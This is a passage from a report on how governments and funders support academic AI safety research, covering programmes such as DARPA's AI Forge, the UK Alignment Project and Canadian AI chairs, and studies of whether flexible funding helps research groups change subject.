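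One of the subjects is interpretability, which means making an AI system's behaviour and decisions understandable. Another is control, where researchers are to find verifiable evidence that a model's behaviour stays within limits, and to prepare for keeping people in charge of more capable models later. The last is adversarial robustness, which means that a system keeps working while an intelligent opponent attacks it. Before the launch, DARPA brought together leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, who agreed on 15 research challenges across these subjects. The organisers plan to review the list every six months.

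Some of this is AI safety research in the narrow sense, which federal agencies had mostly ignored, but the official reasons for funding it are military and commercial. According to DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026), the programme should complement companies' work with research that national security particularly needs, and make it easier for those companies to invest in the same directions. NSF's *AI Forge* adds that shared early-stage research can help industry and federal agencies adopt AI faster.

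As GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes it, the selection process resembles a start-up competition more than an ordinary NSF review. A university joins a forum, and the nonprofit Riverside Research sends members a list of challenges. The university submits a five-page abstract on one of them. A governing council picks some of the teams for a "Pitch Day" and chooses the winners, and Riverside Research then negotiates a subcontract with each winning university. The winning teams later demonstrate their results to the council and are expected to release their work under permissive open-source licences, so other laboratories should be able to build on it.

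Each university may submit only one abstract per round. If several arrive, the organisers evaluate only the first that meets the rules. A small institution such as Dakota State University therefore gets the same number of entries as Carnegie Mellon or Berkeley. A university with several strong safety groups has to choose one or let them compete to submit first. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining a team led by another institution, which does not count against their own university.

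Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. All participants who are not US citizens, including permanent residents, must submit a justification and identity documents and get approval before the pitch stage. American computer science departments rely heavily on doctoral students and postdocs from abroad, so these rules narrow the pool a good deal. They may also discourage professors from naming their best students on a proposal.

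In August 2026 the forum listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. Many universities are plainly interested, though joining a forum takes little effort. Whether AI Forge becomes an important source of money for academic safety research depends on how many teams it funds, and DARPA's announcement did not include a total budget.

### The Alignment Project

Britain instead funded university research through a government AI safety institute, the UK AI Security Institute, which also employs its own researchers. The institute selected 20 projects for its Systemic Safety Grants, which the government announced at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The institute's listed recipients include a University of Leeds team studying cooperation between AI agents in telecommunications and a King's College London researcher studying how groups of AI agents cooperate.

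The Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million at the time), was far more ambitious. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the leading donor in the field, had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. However, the British government programme was partly funded by philanthropy.

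The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for alignment research funding, from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff shortlisted 101 applications for the 60 awards that the institute announced in February 2026. About 1 in 13 of all applications succeeded, compared with about 6 in 10 of those shortlisted.

The AI Security Institute's *How to apply* describes the application procedure. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. Staff judged whether the research was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to produce something usable, and whether the team could deliver it. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its proposal with a "research sponsor", a specialist assigned by the institute. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the final proposals. According to the institute's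 *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), this was to prevent them from arguing for proposals they had helped to write.

Having a sponsor is unusual and probably helps people new to the subject. An economist with a promising idea might know little about how companies train language models, and a month with someone who knows more could prevent a year of work on the wrong problem. The arrangement also lets government researchers influence the details of academic projects before anyone has decided to fund them.

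The winners came from a wide range of disciplines. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour, to AI systems. One of their questions is what a designer should let an AI system remember. Engineers can build a system that forgets chosen information, which people cannot do at will, and this may open up ways of influencing its behaviour that economists have not had to consider. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Current optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. Silverstein's method should reach solutions according to a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether researchers can use this to steer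 training away from misaligned ones.

These projects are better evidence than the NSF awards that a funding call can bring established academics into safety research from other fields. The institute said that applicants without relevant expertise and a record of delivering work were less likely to succeed, but expertise in another discipline could evidently count as relevant. It is too early to know how many of these academics will stay in safety research when the grants end.

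Universities won many of the awards, but the official announcements do not break down the 60 projects by type of organisation. Stanford has at least three, counting the optimiser project and the two in Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. The statistician John Duchi leads one of those, on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Researchers in Tübingen also won awards. Nonprofits and companies could also apply, and one award went to Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. In its system, one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

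Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board guides the research focus, a separate panel assessed the proposals, and the rules cover conflicts of interest from the first stage. Nothing suggests that he influenced the award. But alignment research still has few senior people, so a public fund that wants their advice will often end up funding their organisations.

Ministers promised a second round for summer 2026, but it did not open as planned. By August the AI Security Institute had stated in *The Alignment Project* that applications were closed and that a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes. A professor who had hired someone because of a first award could not count on being able to apply for another.

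### What the grants can pay for

The programmes differ most in how long they last and who may lead a project.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of award | Up to $800,000, or up to $1.5 million for larger projects | £50,000 to £1 million, with more possible | Up to $1.5 million, with computing costed separately |
| Length | Up to three years, or four for larger projects | Usually 6 to 24 months | 12 months |
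| Who may lead | Researchers at US universities and research nonprofits | Employees of universities, nonprofits and some companies in any country | US citizens and permanent residents at US universities and military academies |
| Limit on applications | One per researcher at each deadline | None, if the proposals are distinct | One per university |

An American doctorate usually takes five years or more. The largest NSF grants could fund a student for most of that time, but neither of the newer programmes can. Under the Alignment Project's rules, a grant may pay a doctoral student for work on the project but is not meant to cover a whole doctorate. The shorter terms make sense because a research plan for language models can go out of date in a year. They suit a group that already has researchers, but a department that wants to train new safety researchers needs other money for the remaining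 years.

The British terms are strict in other ways too. The institute pays monthly in arrears once a team has reported on its milestones, so the university must pay salaries first and claim the money back. The agreement is with the university and ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. The money cannot be spent on staff training or on equipment mainly for use after the project. However, the fund covers all eligible costs, including salaries and some overheads, and the institute was willing to delay start dates for new professors who were still recruiting.

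Access to computing may matter as much as funding. The Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in computing, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board for AI Security Institute's Alignment Project* (2025). Teams could ask for cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and other providers, and for dedicated hardware if their experiments needed it for safety reasons. AI Forge teams estimate their computing and model access needs separately from the main budget. Such support eases academics' shortage of computing, but only until the project ends.

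### Other models of public funding

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, committed more money to a single technical idea. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under the mathematician David Dalrymple. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper" around an AI system that manages something like an electricity grid. Researchers would write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of the outcomes to avoid, such as blackouts. The AI system would then have to prove that its proposed actions were likely enough to meet the specification, and a separate program could check the proof. The guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid. NSF's applicants faced the same weakness when they had to state their assumptions.

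ARIA originally meant to give £18 million of the money to a single organisation that would develop AI for writing such models and proofs. It appears to have dropped that plan in 2025 and shifted its effort towards the mathematical tools, because general-purpose models were becoming good at proofs anyway. A programme director with discretion over a budget can make such a change quickly, so the part of the programme that a university team hoped to join may disappear.

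Singapore's government set up the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2022 with S$50 million, and in 2024 designated it as the country's AI safety institute. The centre therefore has both a government and an academic role, and it gives AI safety research a base on campus that does not depend on winning a new funding competition every year or two.

The European Union has funded research networks through its Horizon Europe programme, including ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. ELSA began in 2022 with 26 universities, research institutes and companies. CISPA, a German public research centre for information security, coordinates it. The members work on robustness, privacy and human oversight, so most of the research is safety research in the broad sense.

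### Did the change from "safety" to "security" alter what governments funded?

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The US government dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute that June, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If funding had followed the change in language, grants would have shifted from accidents and unintended behaviour towards attacks and deliberate misuse.

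Britain's first scheme after the change, the Challenge Fund, partly fits that expectation. It opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for universities and nonprofits. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* page lists cyber-attacks, misuse of AI and attempts to get around a model's safeguards as examples of the fund's subjects. But it also mentions failures of AI in hospitals, financial markets and energy grids, which overlap heavily with the subjects of the earlier Systemic Safety Grants.

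The Alignment Project, which opened four months later, does not fit at all. Its subject is unintended behaviour, and the institute put far more money into it than it had offered through the Challenge Fund's small grants. The institute did adapt its language, asking applicants, among other things, how to stop AI systems from taking actions that "pose risks to our collective security", even when the systems attempt them. In this phrasing the AI system itself is the threat, so alignment becomes a security problem without any change in the research.

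So in Britain the new name does not seem to have harmed alignment researchers, and it may have made their work easier to defend inside government. Researchers who study bias and fairness have more reason to complain. Their subjects were already marginal at the institute, and the government had now said openly that they would stay so. Privacy research remained eligible for the Alignment Project if applicants could link it to safety and security risks.

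The change went further in the United States. In 2023 NSF refused to consider research on defending systems against adversaries, but AI Forge made it one of three main subjects. The 2023 call gave healthcare, criminal justice and finance as examples of where safety mattered, while the 2026 challenges came out of meetings with defence and intelligence agencies. An NSF official hoped that AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities for the benefit of U.S. national security". The new framing also affects who can do the research, through the citizenship rule and the checks on foreign participants.

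The decision to put DARPA in charge probably mattered more than vocabulary, because DARPA is a military agency and would have chosen military problems under any name. There is also some continuity, since NSF invited research on the internal logic of models in 2023 and interpretability is one of AI Forge's subjects. A university group that works on interpretability could describe nearly the same project as safety in one application and as national security in the other.

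### Company money in a public fund

The Alignment Project is a coalition of funders that includes the British government, Canadian and Australian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropic funders, and several companies whose products the research studies. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic were among the original backers, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined later. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the £27 million total.

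The objection to this is that a company helping to pay for research on the dangers of its own products has an interest in which dangers the researchers study and how they describe them. When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the project, Capacity's *OpenAI Microsoft boost UK Alignment Project* reported concern about relying too much on foreign technology giants and quoted Mark Boost, who runs the British cloud company Civo. Boost is not neutral, since he competes with Microsoft and Amazon for customers, but people outside the cloud business could share the concern.

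According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment*, the company has no influence on selection, and its money only increases the number of vetted projects that the fund can support. The dates of the first round support this fairly well. Applications closed in September 2025, shortlisted teams had to submit full proposals by mid-October, and the institute planned to decide in November. OpenAI's contribution became public the following February, along with the list of winners. At the average award of about £450,000, its money would pay for roughly a dozen of the 60 projects. If OpenAI's account is right, reviewers already thought these proposals were good enough, but the fund could not have afforded them without OpenAI's money.

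The fund's rules are less reassuring than the statement. They allowed each funder in the coalition to review and score applications by its own criteria and to set its own terms for the teams it paid. They also left any restrictions on publication to be decided case by case, depending on the source of the money. OpenAI's promise does not bind Anthropic or Amazon, which were members when the institute published those rules. The institute therefore had less control over the choice of projects than outsiders might assume, though none of this is evidence that a company turned down an awkward project. The institute could settle much of the doubt by publishing which funder paid for which project and whether any funder used its own criteria.

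A company could also benefit from a properly run selection process without interfering with anyone. The Stanford team will test whether one change to the design of language models makes training converge faster and improves performance. If it does, AI developers will want to use it, whatever its effect on alignment. Companies therefore have ordinary commercial reasons to support this kind of work.

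If the fund had refused money from OpenAI, Microsoft and the other new partners, it would have been £12 million smaller, and some of the 60 teams would probably have got nothing. Companies can also influence a programme without funding it. In AI Forge, representatives of the leading AI companies helped to agree the list of challenges before any university could apply. Helping to choose the research questions may give a company more influence over academic research than paying for a fifth of the work.

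## Does flexible funding help a research group move into AI safety?

Flexible funding probably helps a research group that already wants to move into AI safety, but it seems much less effective at creating that interest. Most of the evidence comes from other sciences, especially biomedicine, where changing subject may well be harder than it is in machine learning.

### The argument for flexible funding

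Reviewers of project grants prefer applicants with good earlier work on the proposed topic, and a group that is changing topic has none. It needs money that isn't tied to its old projects, so that somebody can spend a year or two getting first results. With those results it can compete for project grants on the new topic.

Suppose a professor known for making image classifiers more accurate wants to study whether language models deceive their users. Reviewers will ask why they should fund her instead of a group with three papers on deception. If she has a core budget, she can put a postdoctoral researcher on the question next week and apply a year later with a paper. If all her money comes from grants for image classification, she has to get the funder's permission to change topics, or wait until the grants end and apply without a paper on deception.

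On this view, flexible money supports the researcher while she moves from one set of project grants to the next, and a small amount may be enough. The argument fails if grant reviewers care little about an applicant's record, or if they accept her record in image classification. It also fails if she can get her first safety results without flexible money, or if those results are too weak to win a grant. And she has to want to move into AI safety, since a core budget can also fund more work on image classifiers.

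### What reviewers want to see

Reviewers seem to want early results, though the evidence comes from a few cases. In *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018) compared eight large awards to Dutch research groups in the social sciences, geosciences, mathematics and the humanities. They interviewed about ten members of each group and read the grant proposals. Five awards were project grants of €1.25 million to €2.9 million, and three were Spinoza prizes of €1.5 million each. Nobody can apply for a Spinoza prize, and winners do not have to say in advance how they will use the money. The project grants had unusually generous terms and no set theme, so ordinary grants probably restrict researchers more.

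The geoscientists held three of the project grants, all for developing ways to infer past temperatures from the remains of organisms in sediment. In each case, the group already knew that the method had promise. One professor said her proposal grew out of an accidental finding by a postdoc who was collecting data for something else. By the time she applied, "the innovative breakthrough had already happened". A mathematician failed to win a grant in 2000 for a new approach to an old problem. She later returned to the approach, applied again with stronger signs that it would work, and won.

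In both groups the first results came before the grant, as we would expect if the argument is right. But the geoscientists got theirs as a by-product of other research, apparently without setting money aside for a new topic. According to the science blog Nintil, biomedical researchers commonly do part of the work before they propose it, then spend some of the grant on other things that interest them. Project grants are therefore more flexible than their terms suggest. They may be even more flexible in machine learning, where a student on an image classification grant could run a small experiment on deception in a freely available language model over a few weekends.

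Newcomers may also benefit from the track record of someone already in the field. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, finds that applicants who want to change discipline are at a disadvantage even this early in their careers. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline appears to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage, though the study presents this evidence as suggestive. If grant reviewers judge applicants in the same way, a co-applicant in AI safety might help our professor as much as a year of core funding, and would cost less. Reviewers also have some reason for caution, because the students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

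Groups that work on robustness already have a record in AI safety under the broad definition, so the argument for flexible funding matters most for groups moving into work on loss of control or catastrophic misuse.

### How much a change of subject costs

Even a group that can pay for its first papers on a new topic may find that few people cite them. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, measured how research fares when its authors move away from their earlier work. For each of 25.8 million papers, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its authors had cited before.

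The size of a pivot is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sets of citations. Each set is treated as a list of shares, one for each journal. The similarity is the sum, over all journals, of the product of the journal's two shares, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared shares. A pivot of 0 means the authors cite the same journals in the same proportions as before, and a pivot of 1 means the two sets have no journal in common.

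Suppose a researcher used to give 80 per cent of her citations to journal A and 20 per cent to journal B, and reverses the proportions in a new paper. The products of the old and new shares add up to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Each list has length √(0.8² + 0.2²) = √0.68, so the similarity is 0.32 / 0.68, or about 0.47. The pivot is therefore about 0.53, a substantial move, even though she cites no new journals.

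Hill and colleagues found that 7.4 per cent of the papers with the smallest pivots became highly cited, meaning that they reached the top 5 per cent for their field and year, compared with only 2.2 per cent of those with the largest pivots. The penalty also appeared when outside events drew researchers into new areas, including during the COVID-19 pandemic, despite enormous demand for research on the disease. Sudden public interest in AI safety may therefore not protect everyone who moves into the field from this penalty.

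Hill and colleagues report that the penalty held across fields, career stages and funding contexts, so a group's source of money is unlikely to remove it. Flexible funding can pay for a first paper on deception in language models, but other researchers still have to find the paper useful, and a newcomer is more likely to have missed something that specialists know. This weakens the last step of the argument, because a disappointing first paper may not lead to another grant.

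The figures are averages and do not prove that changing subject lowers the quality of anyone's work. For instance, researchers whose old line of work is failing may be more inclined to move. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous review of an earlier version of the paper, suggests the timing of rewards and changes in journals' preferences as alternative explanations, and criticizes the paper for giving too little attention to the benefits of pivoting. Citations are also an imperfect measure of what a safety funder wants. A careful paper showing that a popular safety method does not work could be very useful to the funder but collect few citations.

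### Do machine learning researchers have far to move?

The same anonymous review questioned the use of journals instead of fields. This choice matters a lot for AI safety because much safety research cites the same conferences as other machine learning research. Suppose a researcher's citations were split 40, 30 and 30 per cent between three big conferences. After she moves into safety, those shares are 35, 30 and 25 per cent, and the remaining 10 per cent goes to a specialist venue she never cited before. If conferences are treated as journals, the same arithmetic gives her a pivot of only about 0.02.

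Her move may really be small. She still uses the same programming tools, trains the same kinds of network and writes for much the same reviewers, so she should face little of the penalty. Alternatively, the measure may not capture most of what changed. She may know how to train a classifier but not how to tell a model that deceives its users from one that is merely wrong, and the conferences in her bibliography would not show this.

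Both readings are inferences from how the measure works. The first seems right for someone who goes from testing image classifiers on noisy photographs to testing language models on hostile prompts. It fits less well for someone who takes up the more speculative questions about loss of control, because that person would have to learn a different literature and find different colleagues.

If most moves from machine learning into safety are small, flexible funding is less necessary than has been argued, because groups can move into the subject gradually within the terms of their existing grants. A small amount of flexible funding would also support more of these moves.

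### Who can move, and when

Laudel and Gläser (2014) found in *Beyond breakthrough research* that universities' core research funding often consists of small sums meant to help researchers prepare applications for outside grants. These sums can pay for a pilot experiment, but they will not support a postdoc for a year.

Laudel and Gläser interviewed 40 researchers in seven European countries. Of these, 32 held European Research Council grants worth about €2 million to €3.5 million over five years, with a flexible budget. Four had applied without success and four had not applied. When asked how else they could have paid for their projects, interviewees thought an equivalent grant existed in only three cases. In the other cases, they would have had to combine several grants, change the project or give it up.

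Flexible funding was attractive in large part because it gave researchers time. One physical scientist expected to spend at least two years setting up an experiment and another year collecting data and writing the first paper. Most other grants lasted two or three years, so they would have run out before the scientist had published anything to support the next application.

These answers are hypothetical, and Laudel and Gläser acknowledge that choosing mostly people with European Research Council grants biases the sample. Reviewers award these grants for a proposed project, so the answers show the value of a long grant with a flexible budget but give little evidence about the freedom to change topic. Although the funder openly invites risky proposals, four grantees hedged by combining a safe part and a risky part in the same proposal.

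An invented example shows how much the mix of funding could matter. Two groups of ten people both want to move into AI safety. Core money pays two people in the first group and six in the second, and grants for work on an older topic pay the rest. In each group, a grant that pays four people ends after the second year. The first group's other grant, which also pays four, runs beyond the third year. Late in the second year, both groups apply for a safety grant that would pay four people. The table gives the largest number of people in each group who could work on safety.

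| | Two people on core money | Six people on core money |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Year 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year 3, if the safety application succeeds | 6 | 10 |
| Year 3, if it fails | 2 | 6 |

The real numbers would be lower, especially in the group with two. One of the two may be the professor, who also teaches and runs the old projects. That leaves one person to try one idea, and if it doesn't work, the group has nothing to show when it applies for funding. The other group could put three people on safety, try several ideas, and keep three on the old topic in case none of the ideas works.

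The end of the second year is also harder for the group with less core money, because four people need new contracts. The professor can apply for funding for safety, where the group has at most one paper, or for the old topic, where it has a long record. A responsible employer might well choose the old topic, which would commit the group to it for several more years.

However, the table only shows who is free to move. Core money often pays permanent staff, who may have spent twenty years on the old topic. The people most willing to change subject are often new doctoral students, and a student with a personal fellowship could start on safety in the first year in either group. But Franssen and colleagues found that postdocs who soon needed another paper for a job or grant took fewer risks, and that doctoral students needed work that would reliably lead to a dissertation. A professor with flexible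 money can assign a postdoc to a new subject, but the postdoc takes on much of the career risk.

### What researchers do with their freedom

Established researchers who win a Spinoza prize can spend the money without submitting a proposal. The leader of the geosciences group decided that it needed someone who knew molecular genetics, but the institute's management refused to create the post. She offered to pay the salary from her prize for five years if the management would take over afterwards, and it agreed. She had no record in genetics and could not have supervised students in it, so Franssen and colleagues find it hard to see how a project proposal could have brought the group into the field. About six years later, the geneticist reported that the group had moved from basic techniques to advanced ones.

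This is very close to what the argument for flexible funding predicts, and an AI group could copy it by hiring a safety researcher. The prize also turned temporary money into a longer-term post, which project grants rarely do. But the group kept its old subject, the history of the climate, and used genetics to study it better.

The other two winners stayed closer to their existing work. The mathematician wanted a livelier department and spent about half of her prize on bringing in a professor who had written a dissertation with her and worked on similar problems. The humanities scholar used hers for a much larger version of a study of European culture that she had outlined before she won. So only one of the three winners used the money to bring in expertise that her group lacked, and none left her subject. All three were also prominent researchers already. Prizes of this kind usually go to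 people who have already won large project grants, and Franssen and colleagues do not recommend them as a general replacement for such grants.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), a larger American study, found stronger effects. It covered biomedical researchers supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a charity that funds people for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them choose their projects. According to MIT News, the study followed 73 researchers, appointed between 1993 and 1995, until 2006. It compared them with 393 winners of early-career prizes and another 92 scientists, all of whom had grants from the National Institutes of Health, the US government's main funder of medical research. The study weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes investigators and compared how each group changed over time.

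In a passage quoted by Nintil, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that the Hughes programme increased the number of papers researchers published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent. Hughes investigators also published 35 per cent more papers that did worse than anything they had published before their appointment. The keywords describing their papers changed more too, which is the most relevant result here because it suggests that they moved into new topics.

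Nintil doubts that the programme caused all of this. The Hughes investigators already had on average 2.28 times as many top 1 per cent papers as the prize winners before their appointments, and 2.65 times as many by the end of their careers. That increase is much smaller than the headline suggests, although this comparison does not adjust for other differences. The statistical method works only if the researchers have measured everything that affected who got an appointment. The selection panel looked for people who had developed a research agenda independent of their mentors', and such people might change direction more often whoever funded them.

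The Hughes appointments also combined freedom of topic with an 80 per cent or better chance of renewal and two years of funding if renewal failed, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. It is similarly hard to tell whether the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs move researchers into safety, since a chairholder who turns to safety may have planned to do so anyway.

A survey experiment avoids some of these problems and gives the argument less support. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked 4,175 professors at large American universities to imagine a sudden grant to spend on any research project. The amount varied at random from $100,000 to $2 million, and the length from two to ten years. Each professor picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five, so random picks would have given each option 40 per cent. About 61 per cent chose to enlarge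 projects already under way, while 33 per cent chose work less related to what they were doing.

In the survey, larger grants did not make professors more likely to take a new research direction. By its estimates, a grant of $2 million instead of $100,000 would raise the share who enlarge existing projects by about 8 percentage points and lower the share who take a new direction by about 5. The evidence for the fall in new directions is weak after adjusting for the number of effects tested. Myers and Tham suggest that starting on a new topic may require scarce resources, such as a postdoc with the right skills, so a small grant is enough to explore and a large one is hard to spend except on existing work. This seems quite plausible in AI safety, where there are few experienced people.

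Longer grants had no clear effect on new directions, and they made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. The professors also valued money far more than time, and would on average have given up only about $50,000 to extend a grant by a year. This is hard to reconcile with how much Laudel and Gläser's interviewees valued their five-year grants, but those interviewees had sought out unusually long grants.

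Only about 3 per cent of the professors invited to the survey completed it, and people may use a real grant differently from an imaginary one. Still, most of these ordinary professors, asked the same question as the elite in the Hughes study, said they would carry on with what they were doing. Myers and Tham conclude that the design of a grant matters more for who applies than for how it changes the people who get it. If they are right, a flexible grant for AI safety would mainly attract researchers who already wanted to make the move. It could still be worth funding, because some of them may not be able to afford to move without it.

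### Krueger's start-up grant at Cambridge

None of this research singles out AI safety groups, but one grant shows what early money can pay for in a new group in the field. On 15 February 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, gave David Krueger $200,000 to set up computing for his deep learning and alignment group at the University of Cambridge. Krueger is now at the University of Montreal. The team behind the fund later started the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

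*David Krueger*, published by the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, gives the reasons for the award. The group had fewer than two graphics processors per member for training neural networks, and none was state of the art. The grantmakers thought a professor with a safety lab could steadily train new researchers. They also hoped that backing one of Europe's first independent alignment groups would draw more attention to the subject there.

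The case fits part of the argument, since a new group had people and ideas but lacked equipment, and a modest sum arrived early enough to help it produce its first papers. The funder reports that the grant supported several publications widely regarded as pioneering. But the funder is judging its own grant, and there is no comparable group that went without the money. Krueger might have found computing elsewhere, perhaps a year later. His account of what he would have done without the grant would be better evidence.

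Krueger was already an alignment researcher when he received the money, which helped him establish a group. Stuart Russell had also chosen safety before Open Philanthropy funded his centre at Berkeley. In both cases, the money determined how much work the researcher could do and with whom, but not his subject. Thomas Dietterich's 2015 award may have come closer to changing a researcher's direction, but it was a project grant rather than flexible funding.

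Funders could test the argument fairly cheaply, because chair programmes keep records of applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed out. They could count both groups' safety papers in the five years before and after the decision, using one definition of safety throughout. If the narrow winners moved into safety more often than the narrow losers, the money would be the most likely explanation.

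### Paying for the subject directly

A funder that wants AI safety research can issue a targeted call for it instead of giving professors flexible funding and hoping they choose the subject. The call can also accept applicants whose track record is in another discipline, as the Alignment Project did, so newcomers have less need of flexible funding to build a record in AI safety first.

The best estimates of what such calls achieve again come from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded to targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health. Each call offered roughly $2 million to $3 million for research on a fairly narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. To find out whether winning changed what scientists studied, he compared those whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits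 on the agency's budget.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, a summary of his own work, Myers (2019) reports that applicants who won targeted funding published more than those who lost, and that their papers were closer to the subject of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years. Targeted money therefore redirected research, but few researchers moved to the new subject permanently.

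Myers also estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change direction, by comparing how much each call offered, how closely it matched each scientist's earlier work, and who applied. If scientists pass up a large sum because the topic is somewhat unfamiliar, switching to it must be hard for them. He found that a scientist would need to expect to receive about $4 million to change research direction by 30 per cent, a common size of change in the data. That is more than any of the agency's usual grants provides. An earlier version of the study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), used a different measure and found that even a qualitatively small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

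A chart in Myers's study, published by the American Economic Association, shows that scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money, but the call's similarity to their earlier work mattered much more. Calls mostly attract scientists who already work on related topics. Myers also found that targeted calls drew more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

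Moving a group into AI safety probably costs less than these prices. A biomedical laboratory that changes subject may need new animals, new equipment and staff with different training, whereas a machine learning group can often keep its computers and most of its skills. But the fading effect should worry safety funders, because recent calls have offered one or two years of money, and the effect took longer than that to fade in medicine. A group that wins such a grant needs other funding afterwards, and the easiest to get may be for its old subject.

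A funder choosing between unconditional grants and a targeted call has to weigh how likely the money is to produce safety work against how long that work will last. Suppose it gives ten professors $1 million each with no conditions. If a third of them try something new, as in Myers and Tham's survey, and a quarter of those choose safety, the funder gets about one new safety group for $10 million. A targeted call would fund ten safety projects for the same money, although several might come from groups already doing similar work and few might outlast the grants.

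Myers knew of no grant just for letting scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Such a grant would suit AI safety quite well. It could pay a machine learning group for a year of reading, pilot experiments and visits to an established safety group. The researchers would have to want to make the change, but they would submit a plan at the end of the year instead of showing safety results when they applied.

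Funders can also fix the field and leave the topic free, as donors do with endowed posts such as those in Tübingen. The holder cannot spend the money on unrelated research, but can drop a line of work that goes nowhere. These posts mostly go to people already committed to the field, so they add safety researchers without drawing anyone from other fields. They may still make it easier for others to move. The professor of image classification, for example, would have a colleague nearby who could read her draft, co-supervise her student and add their name to her first application.

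## How did AI safety gain a place in Canada's national AI institutes?

Since 2017 Canada's federal government has funded five-year chairs for AI professors, who can work on almost anything in AI, and since late 2024 it has also funded small grants only for safety research. All ten of the first safety grants went to teams that included a chairholder. Canada is also a good place to study how much one person can change an institute, because Yoshua Bengio turned to safety while he was scientific director of Mila, the institute he had founded.

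### Three institutes and a federal strategy

Bengio started Mila in 1993, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. It has since become a joint institute of several Quebec institutions, including the Université de Montréal and McGill University. Mila has 197 faculty members and more than 1,200 student researchers, according to its 2024–25 report, *Leading in a New Era*. Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, works closely with the University of Alberta. Members do not have to live near their institute, and both Amii and Toronto's Vector Institute have members who teach at the University of British Columbia.

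The institutes get much of their money through a national AI strategy that the federal government began in March 2017 with C$125 million and asked CIFAR to run. *CIFAR expands AI research chairs, announces new research programs* (Galang, 2019) puts the budget for chairs at C$86.5 million, more than two thirds of the total. In 2021 the government added C$443.8 million, including C$162.2 million over ten years for academic talent and C$185 million over five years for commercialisation (Hemmadi, 2026, *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*). Some of the researchers the strategy supported worked on safety, but the government didn't give the subject its own research budget until several years later.

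### How a Canada CIFAR AI Chair works

A chair is a renewable award that helps an institute and a university pay for a professor and a research group. In May 2026, C$24 million paid for 20 new chairs and 22 renewals, according to BetaKit's *Canada injects millions into AI research program amid "global war" for talent*. That averages about C$570,000 per chair, or C$114,000 a year. CIFAR expects a C$100,000 safety grant to support up to two postdoctoral researchers for a year, so an average chair would pay for a team of about that size.

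Holders seem largely free to choose their topics. CIFAR says the programme provides "long-term funding flexibility", and holders work on subjects from drug discovery to self-driving cars. The new appointments in 2026 included a biologist. A holder who moved from image recognition to AI safety would stay well within the range of work the programme supports. Renewal may limit this freedom somewhat, since someone who changes subject in the fourth year could have few results to report in the fifth.

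The renewed chairs included David Duvenaud and Jeff Clune, both members of the Vector Institute. Duvenaud works on AI safety at the University of Toronto. Clune, a professor at the University of British Columbia, recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up trying to develop self-improving AI. Investors valued it at US$4 billion in its first funding round (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*). Self-improving AI is a clear example of capability research, and many safety researchers think it is a likely route to losing control of AI.

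Clune's chair funds his university research, not his company, though ideas and students move easily between the two. The same programme pays for safety research and for a leading researcher on self-improving AI, which a taxpayer worried about AI might question. CIFAR could reply that the chairs exist to keep strong researchers in Canada, and that a rule against capability research would exclude most of them. That is a reasonable answer for a recruitment programme, but it means that more chairs will bring more safety research only if some of the new holders want to do it.

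### Mila's first safety grant

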